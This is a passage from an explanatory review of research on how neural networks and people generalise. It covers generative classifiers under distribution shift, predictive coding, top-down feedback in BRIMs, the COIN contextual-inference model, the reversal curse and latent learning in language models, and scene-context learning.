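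Li and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how strongly each example affected the parameter updates during training. In a discriminative model of online comments, the effect of ordinary examples soon vanished, while in the generative model it grew slightly.

But a classifier that has learned about the animal may still rely on the background. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background was the more reliable cue in training, so even a perfect generative classifier would call a cow on sand a camel, as would a perfect discriminative one. Generative training should help most when the shortcut is the less reliable cue and a discriminative network relies on it anyway.

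### Five tests with shortcuts

Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on four collections of images and one of text:

- **Waterbirds:** telling water birds from land birds, when the background usually matches the type of bird.
- **CelebA:** deciding whether a person in a portrait has blond hair, when very few of the blond people are men.
- **Camelyon:** classifying microscope slides from a hospital that was not one of the three in the training data.
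- **FMoW:** classifying satellite images from later years and from several regions.
- **CivilComments:** detecting toxic comments, when a mention of a particular group of people can act as a shortcut.

For Camelyon, the shifted score in the table is the accuracy at the new hospital. For the other datasets, it is the accuracy on the group of examples the model was least accurate on, such as blond men. The "best discriminative" column shows the highest shifted score among ordinary training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

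| | Ordinary training, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution | Ordinary training, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

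The generative classifier had the best shifted score every time, but its margin varied widely. On CelebA, training a discriminative network on equal numbers of examples from each class did almost as well, and gave a higher in-distribution score of 94.1%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier did better on the hardest group but misclassified about 20% of in-distribution comments, compared with about 9% for ordinary training. A website that receives mostly in-distribution comments might not accept the extra errors in return for better results on the hardest group.

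The large gain on Waterbirds depended partly on a separate network, trained on other photographs, that compressed the images for the diffusion models. When the researchers replaced this network with a simple compression method fitted to each test's own training images, the shifted score on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the best discriminative score. On Camelyon, the simpler method did better, at 93.8%.

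Extra parameters don't seem to explain the results. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative image network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. For CivilComments, the researchers compared two models with the same architecture and number of parameters. The discriminative model scored 35.7% on the hardest group, and the generative model scored 61.4%. Training the discriminative model to also predict the words of each comment, without first giving it the class, did not help. It scored 35.4%.

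Extra computation is harder to rule out as an explanation for the image results, because the diffusion model needed 200 passes to decide between two classes, while a discriminative network needed one. In the matched text comparison, however, the generative model needed only two passes.

### Reliable features and effective robustness

To find out when generative training helps, Li and colleagues compared two linear classifiers on artificial data. Each example belonged to class +1 or −1 and had one core feature, one shortcut and 1,024 noise features. The core feature was the class plus random variation with a standard deviation σ of 0.15. The shortcut's sign matched the class 90% of the time.

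The discriminative classifier was logistic regression. The generative one was linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. If the features vary independently within a class, it gives each of them a weight of:

*w* = (mean in class +1 − mean in class −1) / variance within a class

The core feature has means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225, so its weight is 2 / 0.0225, or about 89. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its means are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is about 4.4. The core feature therefore easily outweighs the shortcut when the two disagree. If σ rises to 0.6, the core feature's variance also becomes 0.36 and its weight drops to about 5.6, not much more than the shortcut's.

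In the experiments with σ at 0.15, the generative classifier gave almost no weight to the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. With σ at 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. The generative classifier favours whichever feature varies least within a class, which helps only if that feature still predicts the class after the shift.

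Li and colleagues also report that generative classifiers showed effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under shift than their in-distribution accuracy would predict. They found it on CelebA, CivilComments and two additional datasets whose test sets contained new varieties of familiar categories, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were more accurate than the discriminative ones both in-distribution and under shift, but the relationship between the two accuracies was the same.

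The case for broader training assumes that special methods add little when the data are equal, and these results count against that premise. The DomainBed comparison supported it, but most of the methods tested there still produced discriminative networks. On CelebA, even a discriminative network first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs had less effective robustness than the generative classifier.

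### Cost and unfamiliar inputs

A generative classifier has to evaluate every class separately. With 100 noise samples per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 100,000 passes for one photograph. A program could reduce this number by testing a few classes roughly and examining only the best ones more closely, as Li and colleagues did for the satellite images. They still describe the amount of computation these classifiers need as impractically high, especially for diffusion models.

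A larger generative model doesn't always help. Adding parameters improved accuracy under distribution shift on the satellite images and the comments, but on Camelyon a small model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size.

Generative models can also assign a high likelihood to data unlike anything in their training, so a high likelihood is poor evidence that an input is familiar. For example, suppose a model describes 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a typical example, the squares of the measurements add up to about 1,000. An input in which every measurement is 0 will practically never occur, yet the model gives it a probability density about e⁵⁰⁰ times higher than that of a typical example, because 0 is the most probable value for each measurement.

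This matters less for choosing between classes, because the classifier only compares likelihoods. On CelebA, one model reached 90% accuracy while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws. But a classifier that only compares likelihoods has to choose a class even when none fits. Given a photograph of a bicycle, a bird classifier has to call it a water bird or a land bird, and the likelihood of the chosen class might not indicate that the image shows neither.

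All five tests kept the original task. Even the hardest groups were mostly rare in training rather than absent, so the results show better use of scarce examples and some transfer to new hospitals and years. They don't show whether a generative classifier can apply a concept to something it has no class for.

### Predicting the layer below

Generative classifiers evaluate every class in full, but a network can also start with one interpretation and improve it. In predictive coding, each higher layer predicts the activity of the layer below, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual activity to revise its own. Rao and Ballard described the best-known version, a model of the brain's visual cortex, in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999).

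In a simple linear form, let *x* be the activity of the lower layer and *r* the state of the layer above it. The upper layer predicts that *x* will equal *Ur*, where *U* is a table of learned connection strengths. A still higher layer predicts that *r* will equal *r*ₜ. The network searches for the state that minimises the total squared error:

E = ‖*x* − *Ur*‖² / 2σ² + ‖*r* − *r*ₜ‖² / 2σₜ²

The variances σ² and σₜ² express how unreliable the data and the higher prediction are. Moving *r* a small step downhill on this error gives the update, in which η sets the size of the step:

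*r* ← *r* + η [*U*ᵀ(*x* − *Ur*) / σ² + (*r*ₜ − *r*) / σₜ²]

The first term in the brackets pulls *r* towards a state that explains the data, and the second pulls it towards what the higher layer predicts. The transposed table *U*ᵀ carries errors upwards through the same connections that carry predictions down. *Hierarchical Predictive Coding Models in a Deep-Learning Framework* (2020) also derives the update from squared error, and stresses that predictions travel only downwards and errors only upwards.

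Suppose a network has a single unit with *U* = 1, the data value is 10, the higher layer predicts 6 and *r* starts at 4. If both variances are 1 and η is 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × (6 + 2) = 0.8, which brings *r* to 4.8. Repeated steps take it to 8, halfway between the data and the prediction. If the data are noisier, with a variance of 3, *r* settles at 7, closer to the prediction. The network combines the data and the prediction much as Bayes' rule would, and *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes the method as a form of Bayesian inference.

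After the states settle, the network can learn by adjusting *U* to reduce the remaining error. When Rao and Ballard trained such a network on natural images, some of its units came to respond to edges as simple cells in the visual cortex do. Some of the error-carrying units responded less to a line when it grew longer, as some real cells also do. These results are evidence for the model as an account of the brain, but researchers have to test separately whether the same process helps a machine handle altered images.

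### Feedback and noisy images

In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added predictive coding to two networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They left the original connections unchanged and used only clean images to train new feedback connections, which reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. The network first classifies a photograph in the ordinary way, then updates its layers over several steps. Each update combines the signal from below, the prediction from above, the layer's previous state and a correction for the remaining error.

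Before these steps begin, the modified network gives the same answers as the original, so any later change must come from the steps. Accuracy rose from step to step on images with added random noise, but fell slightly on clean images. The network's activity for a noisy image also became more like its activity for the clean version, even though it was given only the noisy one. This supports the idea that top-down predictions can fill in what noise has obscured.

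The benefit was narrower on a standard set of 19 kinds of image damage. With their initial settings, the networks improved on four kinds of noise but not in the overall score, which rose after Choksi and colleagues tuned how strongly each signal counted. ResNet networks were harder to improve. They always gained when the researchers tuned them separately for each kind of noise, but it was difficult to find one group of settings that worked for all kinds. In ordinary use, no one would know in advance which settings to choose.

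In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) used this tuning to test when feedback is useful. They froze the connections and used an automatic search to set the strength of each signal for a given type and amount of noise. As the noise increased, the search gave more weight to feedback. In deeper networks, it gave feedback the most weight in the lower layers, which noise disrupts first.

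They also compared a small network using predictive coding with several ordinary ones, including versions with more layers, more features or larger filters. The predictive network beat all of them at every noise level, so its advantage didn't come just from having more parameters. However, its settings had been fitted to noisy images, while the ordinary networks had learned only from clean ones. A fairer test would also fit a few of the ordinary networks' parameters to each kind of noise.

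Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. The researchers removed the top-down signal and retuned the remaining settings to the noise. The network then did worse under strong noise, which suggests that the feedback itself contributed. Feedback trained to reconstruct clean images also worked better than feedback trained to improve classification directly.

In the larger networks, the gain depended on how much tuning the researchers allowed. When all layers of a ResNet-18 shared the same settings, accuracy improved only marginally. Giving each block of layers its own settings raised accuracy by about 6% on average at the highest noise level. In EfficientNetB0, the gains exceeded 20% for one kind of noise and 15% for another.

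The experiments suggest that repeated correction towards a learned prediction is a useful computation, but they can't establish that it needs feedback wiring, because these networks could be unrolled into feedforward ones. Every test used the original categories and changed only the quality of the picture.

### Two kinds of predictive coding at scale

*Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) distinguishes generative predictive coding networks like Rao and Ballard's, in which each layer predicts the one below, from discriminative ones, in which each layer predicts the one above. Researchers have recently trained much larger predictive coding networks, but most of these are discriminative. They serve mainly as an alternative to backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, which sends error information back through every layer in sequence. With predictive coding,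 each layer can adjust itself using only its neighbours' signals, as a brain or a low-power chip might have to.

For a network with layers *h*₁ to *h*_L, where *f*_k computes layer *k* from the layer before it, the quantity to minimise is:

E = ½ Σ ‖*h*_k − *f*_k(*h*_{k−1})‖²

During training, the correct answer shifts the activity of a predictive coding network's last layer, which creates errors that spread backwards. In use there is no correct answer, so an ordinary forward pass makes every error zero. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) note in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* that such networks behave like feedforward networks at test time. The networks use top-down signals to learn but not to interpret a new image.

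Kerjan and colleagues were the first to train a predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet. Their ten-layer network left the right label out of its top five guesses for 13.2% of test images, which is slightly better than AlexNet's 15.3% in 2012 but worse than the 12.2% for the same network trained by backpropagation. Earlier predictive coding networks had been trained on nothing larger than Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and much smaller pictures.

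Deep networks have been persistently hard to train, because errors have to spread from the last layer to the first. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the standard method's accuracy drops significantly as layers are added, and describes changes that largely prevent this. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. Seely and Gould gave each layer a running total of its past errors, and matched backpropagation at the same depth on small pictures of clothing.

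In *SpatialPC*, Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) cite a network with 1,000 layers and try to shorten the path a signal has to travel. They fold a long chain of units into a flat grid and connect neighbours, so that a signal can cross a chain of 65,536 units in 258 steps. They have so far trained versions with up to 256 units, which reached 97.6% accuracy on handwritten digits.

The better these methods work, the more closely they tend to reproduce ordinary training. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) shows that, with suitable scaling, predictive coding changes the parameters in the same way as backpropagation when networks are much wider than they are deep. If a network has similar parameters to one trained with backpropagation and also runs in a single forward pass, there is no obvious reason to expect it to handle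 unfamiliar images better.

Predictive coding may still reduce the computation needed to adapt a network after a shift. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) trained a network by backpropagation, then retrained it on altered data with predictive coding. The network reached 87.7% accuracy, close to the 88.2% baseline. Because the network was retrained on the altered data, the experiment doesn't test whether the network could have handled that data using what it had already learned.

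### Learning when to use top-down signals

The feedback in *Predify* has the same strength for every image. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mittal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bidirectional Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (BRIMs), a network that adjusts at every step how much feedback it uses from higher layers. BRIMs is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal state between items.

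BRIMs has two layers, each divided into small modules. At every step, a module in the lower layer can draw on the current input, on the upper layer's state from the previous step, or on an empty signal that contains nothing. It chooses by attention, in which the module produces a query, *Q*, and each source offers a key, *K*, and a value, *V*. The module receives:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the matches between query and keys into shares that add up to one. If the upper layer's share is 0.8, most of the information the module receives is top-down. Only the modules to which the available information is most relevant update at that step.

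In one experiment, the network read small colour photographs pixel by pixel and then named the object. The higher level received only 2.86% of the attention on average, but for 95.1% of the images it received at least half the attention five or more times. Its share increased when the researchers replaced some pixels with random values and, in a different task, when a ball the network was tracking passed behind a curtain.

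The network learned from the task to rely on expectations when the data were poor. However, the share of attention given to the higher level doesn't measure how much its signal matters, since one brief moment of attention could change the answer and many others could change nothing. Removing the top-down connections is a better test of their importance.

Mittal and colleagues ran that test on three kinds of two-layer network. The networks were trained on 16 × 16 pixel colour photographs or 14 × 14 pixel handwritten digits, then classified larger versions. The table shows their accuracy at the largest sizes, 32 × 32 for the photographs and 24 × 24 for the digits. An LSTM is a widely used recurrent network without separate modules.

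| | Photographs, no feedback | Photographs, with feedback | Digits, no feedback | Digits, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 33.2% | 42.1% | 22.9% | 25.3% |
| LSTM with attention | 40.0% | 43.0% | 31.0% | 20.8% |
| Modules with attention | 46.8% | 52.2% | 50.3% | 51.4% |

Feedback helped every network with the photographs, but with the digits it made little difference to two networks and considerably worsened the third. Most of BRIMs' improvement over a one-layer LSTM on the photographs came from dividing the network into layers and modules with attention. This added almost 15 percentage points to the LSTM's 32.2%, and feedback added another five.

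Extra computation probably doesn't explain those five points. The feedback comes from a state the network has already calculated for the previous pixel, so it requires no additional steps. BRIMs and the LSTM each had about 1.5 million parameters, and larger LSTMs did slightly worse.

### From larger pictures to new problems

A larger picture changes the length of the sequence and the distance between related pixels, so these tests go beyond adding noise. But the objects and the task stay the same. Mittal and colleagues came closer to testing new content when they trained BRIMs on videos of moving digits from 0 to 7. BRIMs then predicted the motion of 8s and 9s better than an existing video model. The two models differed in many ways besides feedback, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the top-down signal.

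An adding task tested whether BRIMs could extend a rule. The network received a long stream of numbers with two of them marked, and learned to give the sum of those two. At test time the researchers marked more. With three marked numbers, BRIMs had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.46 for an LSTM and 1.0 for a guess based only on how many numbers were marked. With ten, BRIMs had an error of 11.9, worse than the guess at 9.2. What the network learned carried over to slightly longer sums, but it wasn't a general method for adding however many numbers were marked.

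BRIMs also did better than a one-layer modular network in seven of ten Atari games. The researchers trained BRIMs on each game separately, so this experiment, unlike the one in which DORA went from Breakout to Pong, didn't test transfer between games.

A related design would let distant parts of a network share information directly. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain broadcasts the contents of conscious thought to many specialised processes. In a shared-workspace network, modules compete to write to a small store that all of them can read. A concept recognised by one module could then guide another that has never encountered it in that setting. Mittal and colleagues cite the theory as an influence on BRIMs, but BRIMs passes top-down signals only from one layer to the next. Its modules are also much smaller than the face or object recognisers the theory usually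 describes.

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) list top-down influence among the assumptions they think developers should build into networks. They argue that larger and more varied datasets are important but won't be enough to produce humanlike transfer. They compare built-in assumptions to "training data in disguise" and accept that even good ones may help less when a network has a very large amount of real data. BRIMs was a small network trained on small datasets, where such an assumption should help most.

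## Contextual inference and the retrieval of relevant experience

A system that can fit a concept to new data still has to choose which concept to fit, and Guerin's account of projection leaves that choice open. One way to choose is contextual inference, in which the system works out which known context it is in so that it uses and updates the matching knowledge. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* explains that someone about to lift an object can judge from its size and texture whether it belongs with the heavy or the light things they have lifted before. That judgement selects the knowledge, which projection would then map onto the data, for instance by working out which part of the object can serve as a handle.

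The choice is difficult because contexts are seldom labeled. *Structuring the World*, a review of statistical learning, notes that people rarely know for certain when the context has changed or whether the new one is familiar.

### How the COIN model works

Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, developed a mathematical account of this process for movement. Their COIN model (short for contextual inference) keeps a separate memory for each context. Each memory holds an estimate of something that affects the movement, such as an object's weight. For every movement, the learner goes through four steps:

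1. Before moving, it combines what it expected after the last movement with any new cue, such as the object's appearance. This gives a predicted probability for each context.
2. It averages the memories' estimates, weighted by those probabilities, and moves accordingly.
3. After moving, it revises the probabilities in the light of the feedback. A context's revised probability is its responsibility.
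4. It corrects every memory in proportion to its context's responsibility.

Suppose a person is about to lift a milk carton that seems equally likely to be full or nearly empty. The seal looks unbroken, which has a probability of 0.8 if the carton is full and 0.2 if it is nearly empty. Bayes' rule gives predicted probabilities of 0.8 for full and 0.2 for nearly empty. If a full carton takes 10 newtons to lift and a nearly empty one takes 2, the person applies 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 newtons.

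The carton shoots upwards and seems to weigh only about 4 newtons. This feedback has a likelihood of 0.1 if the carton is full and 0.6 if it is nearly empty. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives scores of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for full and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for nearly empty. Dividing each score by their sum gives responsibilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

Both memories now change, each in proportion to the probability of its context. Suppose a person who was certain of the context would correct the matching memory by half its error. The estimate for full cartons is 6 newtons too high, so it falls by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, to 8.8. The estimate for nearly empty cartons is 2 newtons too low, so it rises by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, to 2.6. If contexts persist nine times out of ten, the person's probability that the next carton is full is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42.

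The model also allows for a novel context, whose broad predictions give almost any feedback a small likelihood. Suppose this context has a predicted probability of 0.1, and the carton turns out to be frozen to the shelf. If that feedback has a likelihood of 0.001 under each known context and 0.05 under the novel one, the novel context's responsibility rises to about 0.85, which is also the probability that the model creates a new memory.

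### Skills that seem to disappear

Heald and colleagues tested the model by having eight participants move a robotic handle to a target 12 cm away. Participants first made 50 movements without interference. For the next 125, the robot pushed the hand to one side, and they learned to push back. The robot then pushed in the opposite direction for 15 movements, after which participants had almost stopped compensating for the original force. In the last phase, the robot kept the hand on a straight path and measured how hard participants pushed sideways. They began to compensate for the original force again, although it was no longer there.

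Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery. An older explanation, the dual-rate model, proposes one memory that learns and forgets quickly and another that does both slowly. The fast memory learns the opposite force but soon forgets it, so the slow memory's response to the original force reappears. COIN attributes the recovery to a change in the inferred context. The learner soon concludes that the original force has probably returned, because most of the earlier movements involved it. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute describes the move from the dual-rate model to COIN as replacing two learning mechanisms with one.

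To distinguish between the explanations, the researchers had another eight people make two movements with the original force near the start of the last phase. The dual-rate model predicts a brief response that quickly fades. In COIN, two movements are enough to identify the old context, so the skill should return strongly and last. Participants' compensation returned and lasted until the end of the experiment. COIN fitted the data better than the dual-rate model for six of the eight people in each group. The groups were small, but the two models predicted clearly different patterns.

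Another experiment tested whether people update several memories at once. Twenty-four participants learned two opposite forces, each with its own visual cue. The researchers then sometimes paired a cue with the wrong force and measured how much a single movement changed the memory for the first context. That memory changed most when both the cue and the force matched the first context, less when only one did, and least when neither did. These differences were not significant before training.

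Heald and colleagues distinguish changing memories (proper learning) from changing which memories a person uses (apparent learning). People usually adapt to a force faster the second time they meet it, and researchers had often attributed this to a higher learning rate. COIN reproduced the effect in another team's data, using settings fitted to Heald and colleagues' own participants. The model adapted faster the second time because the old context became probable sooner. Quick success in a changed situation can therefore come from selecting an old skill, with little new learning.

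Other models explain some of the same behaviour. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* applies a standard model of conditioning, in which cues gradually become associated with responses. The model explains how arbitrary cues can come to trigger a movement, but its basic form doesn't account for spontaneous recovery or faster relearning. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* describes several processes that update in parallel, sometimes with no immediate effect on behaviour, as in COIN, but without COIN's probabilistic basis. The experiments are good evidence that people store and switch between several motor memories, but weaker evidence that the brain calculates the probabilities as COIN does.

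### Facts that work in one direction

Language models can also store knowledge but fail to use it when asked about it in a different way. In the "reversal curse", a model trained on "A is B" can't answer a question that starts from B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

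GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but never when they put the name first. In the latter case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. The researchers had included 30 paraphrases of each fact, and other facts in both orders, but the model still didn't learn to reverse the facts it was tested on.

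Next-word prediction is a likely cause. Training on a sentence that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" makes the title more probable after the name, but it does not make the name more probable after the title. The models are able to reverse the statement, since they can answer the question when the original sentence is in the prompt.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the reversal has to be logically valid. "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle was Plato's student, not that Aristotle taught Plato, so a model that just swapped the names would make a different mistake.

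Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in training, or in which order. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information, although models without such training showed the same pattern.

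People find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no comparable total failure in humans. The students who remembered the fortress story but didn't use it without a hint are a closer parallel.

### Learning for a later task

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal failure as one case of a wider problem. Latent learning means picking up information that is irrelevant to the present task but may help with a later one. The term comes from early experiments with rats in mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but went straight to the right place when they later became hungry or thirsty.

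Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on four kinds of task:

- **Codebooks:** The model learned 4,096 codes, each of which translated 40 symbols into others. It saw complete definitions, but for some codes, certain symbols never appeared in the practice messages. The test messages used only those symbols.
- **Reversals:** The model learned 20,000 relations between invented entities, and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The test asked for the missing 200.
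- **Semantic structure:** The model read longer texts about a hierarchy of categories, then answered questions that required reversing a fact or combining two.
- **Mazes:** An agent practised finding 15 of the 20 objects in each maze. The test was to find the other five, which it had often passed.

Ordinary models scored close to zero on the first two tests because they couldn't combine the information and the skill they already had. They could recite a code's definition from memory, and they could encode the test messages when the definition was in the prompt.

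The proposed remedy is episodic retrieval, which puts a record of a relevant past experience back into the model's input. Many commercial systems do something similar when they search a collection of documents before answering. Lampinen and colleagues used an "oracle" retriever, which always supplied at least one relevant training example, usually among several irrelevant ones. With it, the models did very well on both the codebooks and the reversals.

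The benefits were smaller elsewhere. In the semantic tests, even ordinary models did fairly well when associations pointed to the answer. For example, if every other bird in the text has wings, a model can guess that eagles do too. In the mazes, retrieval helped agents find the untrained objects, but they remained much better at finding the trained ones.

Retrieved examples improved results on the reversal test only when they were relevant. Models also had to learn how to use them. In the successful experiments, some training documents contained both a piece of information and its use, such as a relation followed by its reverse. Without these documents, models with the oracle scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks. Some agents likewise failed when each training episode had only one goal, or when they had practised in 100 mazes instead of 3,072. Retrieval therefore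 doesn't replace broad training, because models need suitably varied training to learn to use what they retrieve.

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) uses "latent learning" in a different sense, which concerns how to train a model rather than whether it can use a stored fact in a new way. Models that first practised without rewards later gained more from rewarded training than models rewarded throughout.

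### Whether current models still fail

One early remedy was to train models on text both forwards and backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this while keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order, which greatly improved the models' ability to recall facts in the opposite order. They also explained that training on the whole internet doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so many may never appear in the other order.

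Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing the training data in another way (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*). Models that predict one word after another therefore do not inevitably fail at reversals.

A model can also learn to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two versions of this method on facts about invented celebrities. The two versions reached 86.4% and 45.0% accuracy on reversed questions, while standard training stayed near zero. But accuracy dropped to zero if the hidden words never included the names the test asked for. The models also represented a fact and its reverse very differently. They seem to have stored each fact twice, once in each direction, instead of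 learning to reverse facts in general. The researchers looked only for linear connections between the two representations, so a more complicated one may exist.

Another approach changes how the model searches its stored facts without changing the facts themselves. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) added new facts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it to write out what it recalled before answering. On questions that combined two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. The training also helped with a second set of facts that it hadn't covered, where the rival method of adding worked-out inferences to the training data brought no improvement.

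Pure reversals remained difficult. Given a description, the model recalled people one at a time and checked whether each fitted. This avoids reversal because the model only has to go from a name to a description, the direction it learned. It fails if the model never recalls the right name or recalls a description incorrectly. Accuracy on the first attempt was low, and well below the model's accuracy when the facts were in its prompt.

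With real facts, the gap is now much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the part of the article that led up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts from questions in the original direction and 74% from reversed ones. Written reasoning reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two.

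These results are consistent with the near-total failures on invented facts. Many facts on Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere in both orders, which would hide the problem. The experiments with invented facts control the order, and they still found the failure in 2026. None of these studies included GPT-6 or the other leading models of late 2026, so the size of the gap in those models is uncertain.

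Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They concluded that models store the association in both directions but have difficulty retrieving it in one. Another possible explanation is that when the options are in the prompt, a model can start from each name and check whether its description fits. It could then succeed without having stored the reverse association.

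### In-context learning as inference

The reversal experiments show that models use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt. One theory is that a prompt works by helping the model infer a context. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then ends with Marie Curie. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The paper's explanation is that GPT-3 has learned from many biographies that nationalities often follow names, and it infers from the examples that this pattern applies.

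They call such a pattern a concept. For a finite set of concepts, the prediction is:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt)

COIN uses the same kind of weighted average to choose a movement. More examples concentrate the weight on one concept, as more bus numbers did in the airport example.

Prompts are also unlike ordinary documents. A biography doesn't usually jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi, and each jump may mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that inference still succeeds with enough examples, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the jumps obscure. The proof assumes the concept was among those that generated the training documents. It explains how a model could select a concept it already knows, but not how it could learn a new task from a prompt.

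They also trained small networks on artificial documents, each with its own hidden concept. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. The theory doesn't explain why larger networks learned better from prompts even when they predicted the training documents no more accurately than smaller ones.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that it is not. In one example, a model sees the results for the first 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the next patient's result. If the model first generates results for other patients, these contain no new evidence, so on average they shouldn't change its prediction. This requirement is called the martingale property.

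Suppose the model gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. If it first generates an imaginary patient who recovers, it might raise this estimate to 65%, and if it generates one who doesn't, it might lower the estimate to 52.5%. The average is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 52.5% = 60%, as it should be. An average of 70% would mean that the model had raised its estimate without any evidence.

Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated the requirement in some settings. They often met it over short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. These models are now old, but the drift is a good reason not to treat a language model's probabilities like a careful statistician's.

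It is weaker evidence against Xie's theory. The test assumes that the order of the patients doesn't matter, but order does matter in the documents in Xie's theory. A model could apply Bayes' rule correctly to what it had learned from such documents and still fail the test. It could also infer the right concept but give inaccurate probabilities.

### Context in scenes

People also learn which objects belong in which surroundings. Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room*, studied this by replacing household objects in simulated rooms with unfamiliar shapes called fribbles. One fribble might appear wherever a microwave normally would. Participants watched 40 short clips, then tried to identify the fribble in 40 more clips where a black box covered it. Among 160 people tested online, those who never saw labels for the fribbles did better than chance, though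 far from perfectly, and labels helped only slightly.

The researchers also built SeCo, a network that learns such associations from unlabelled scenes. SeCo finds likely objects, then processes each object in detail and its surroundings more coarsely. A learned memory stores links between objects and their surroundings. When an object is hidden, SeCo uses the surroundings to retrieve a representation of what probably belongs there.

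SeCo identified the hidden fribbles more accurately than people or the other networks, although it had not been trained on the simulated rooms. In another experiment, 437 people chose where to place a missing object in a scene, and SeCo's choices matched theirs more closely than the other models' choices did.

The comparison between SeCo and people is hard to interpret because they were trained so differently. SeCo had learned from large collections of photographs, while the online participants had only brief experience of the fribbles. Participants who had longer and better-organised training in a laboratory scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the online participants. SeCo's score also doesn't show how much its memory contributed, because the other networks differed from SeCo in several ways.

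The identification test hid the object completely, so the result doesn't show whether clear visual evidence would override context in SeCo. A network that relied too heavily on context might mistake an elephant in a kitchen for a refrigerator.

### Finding the right experience

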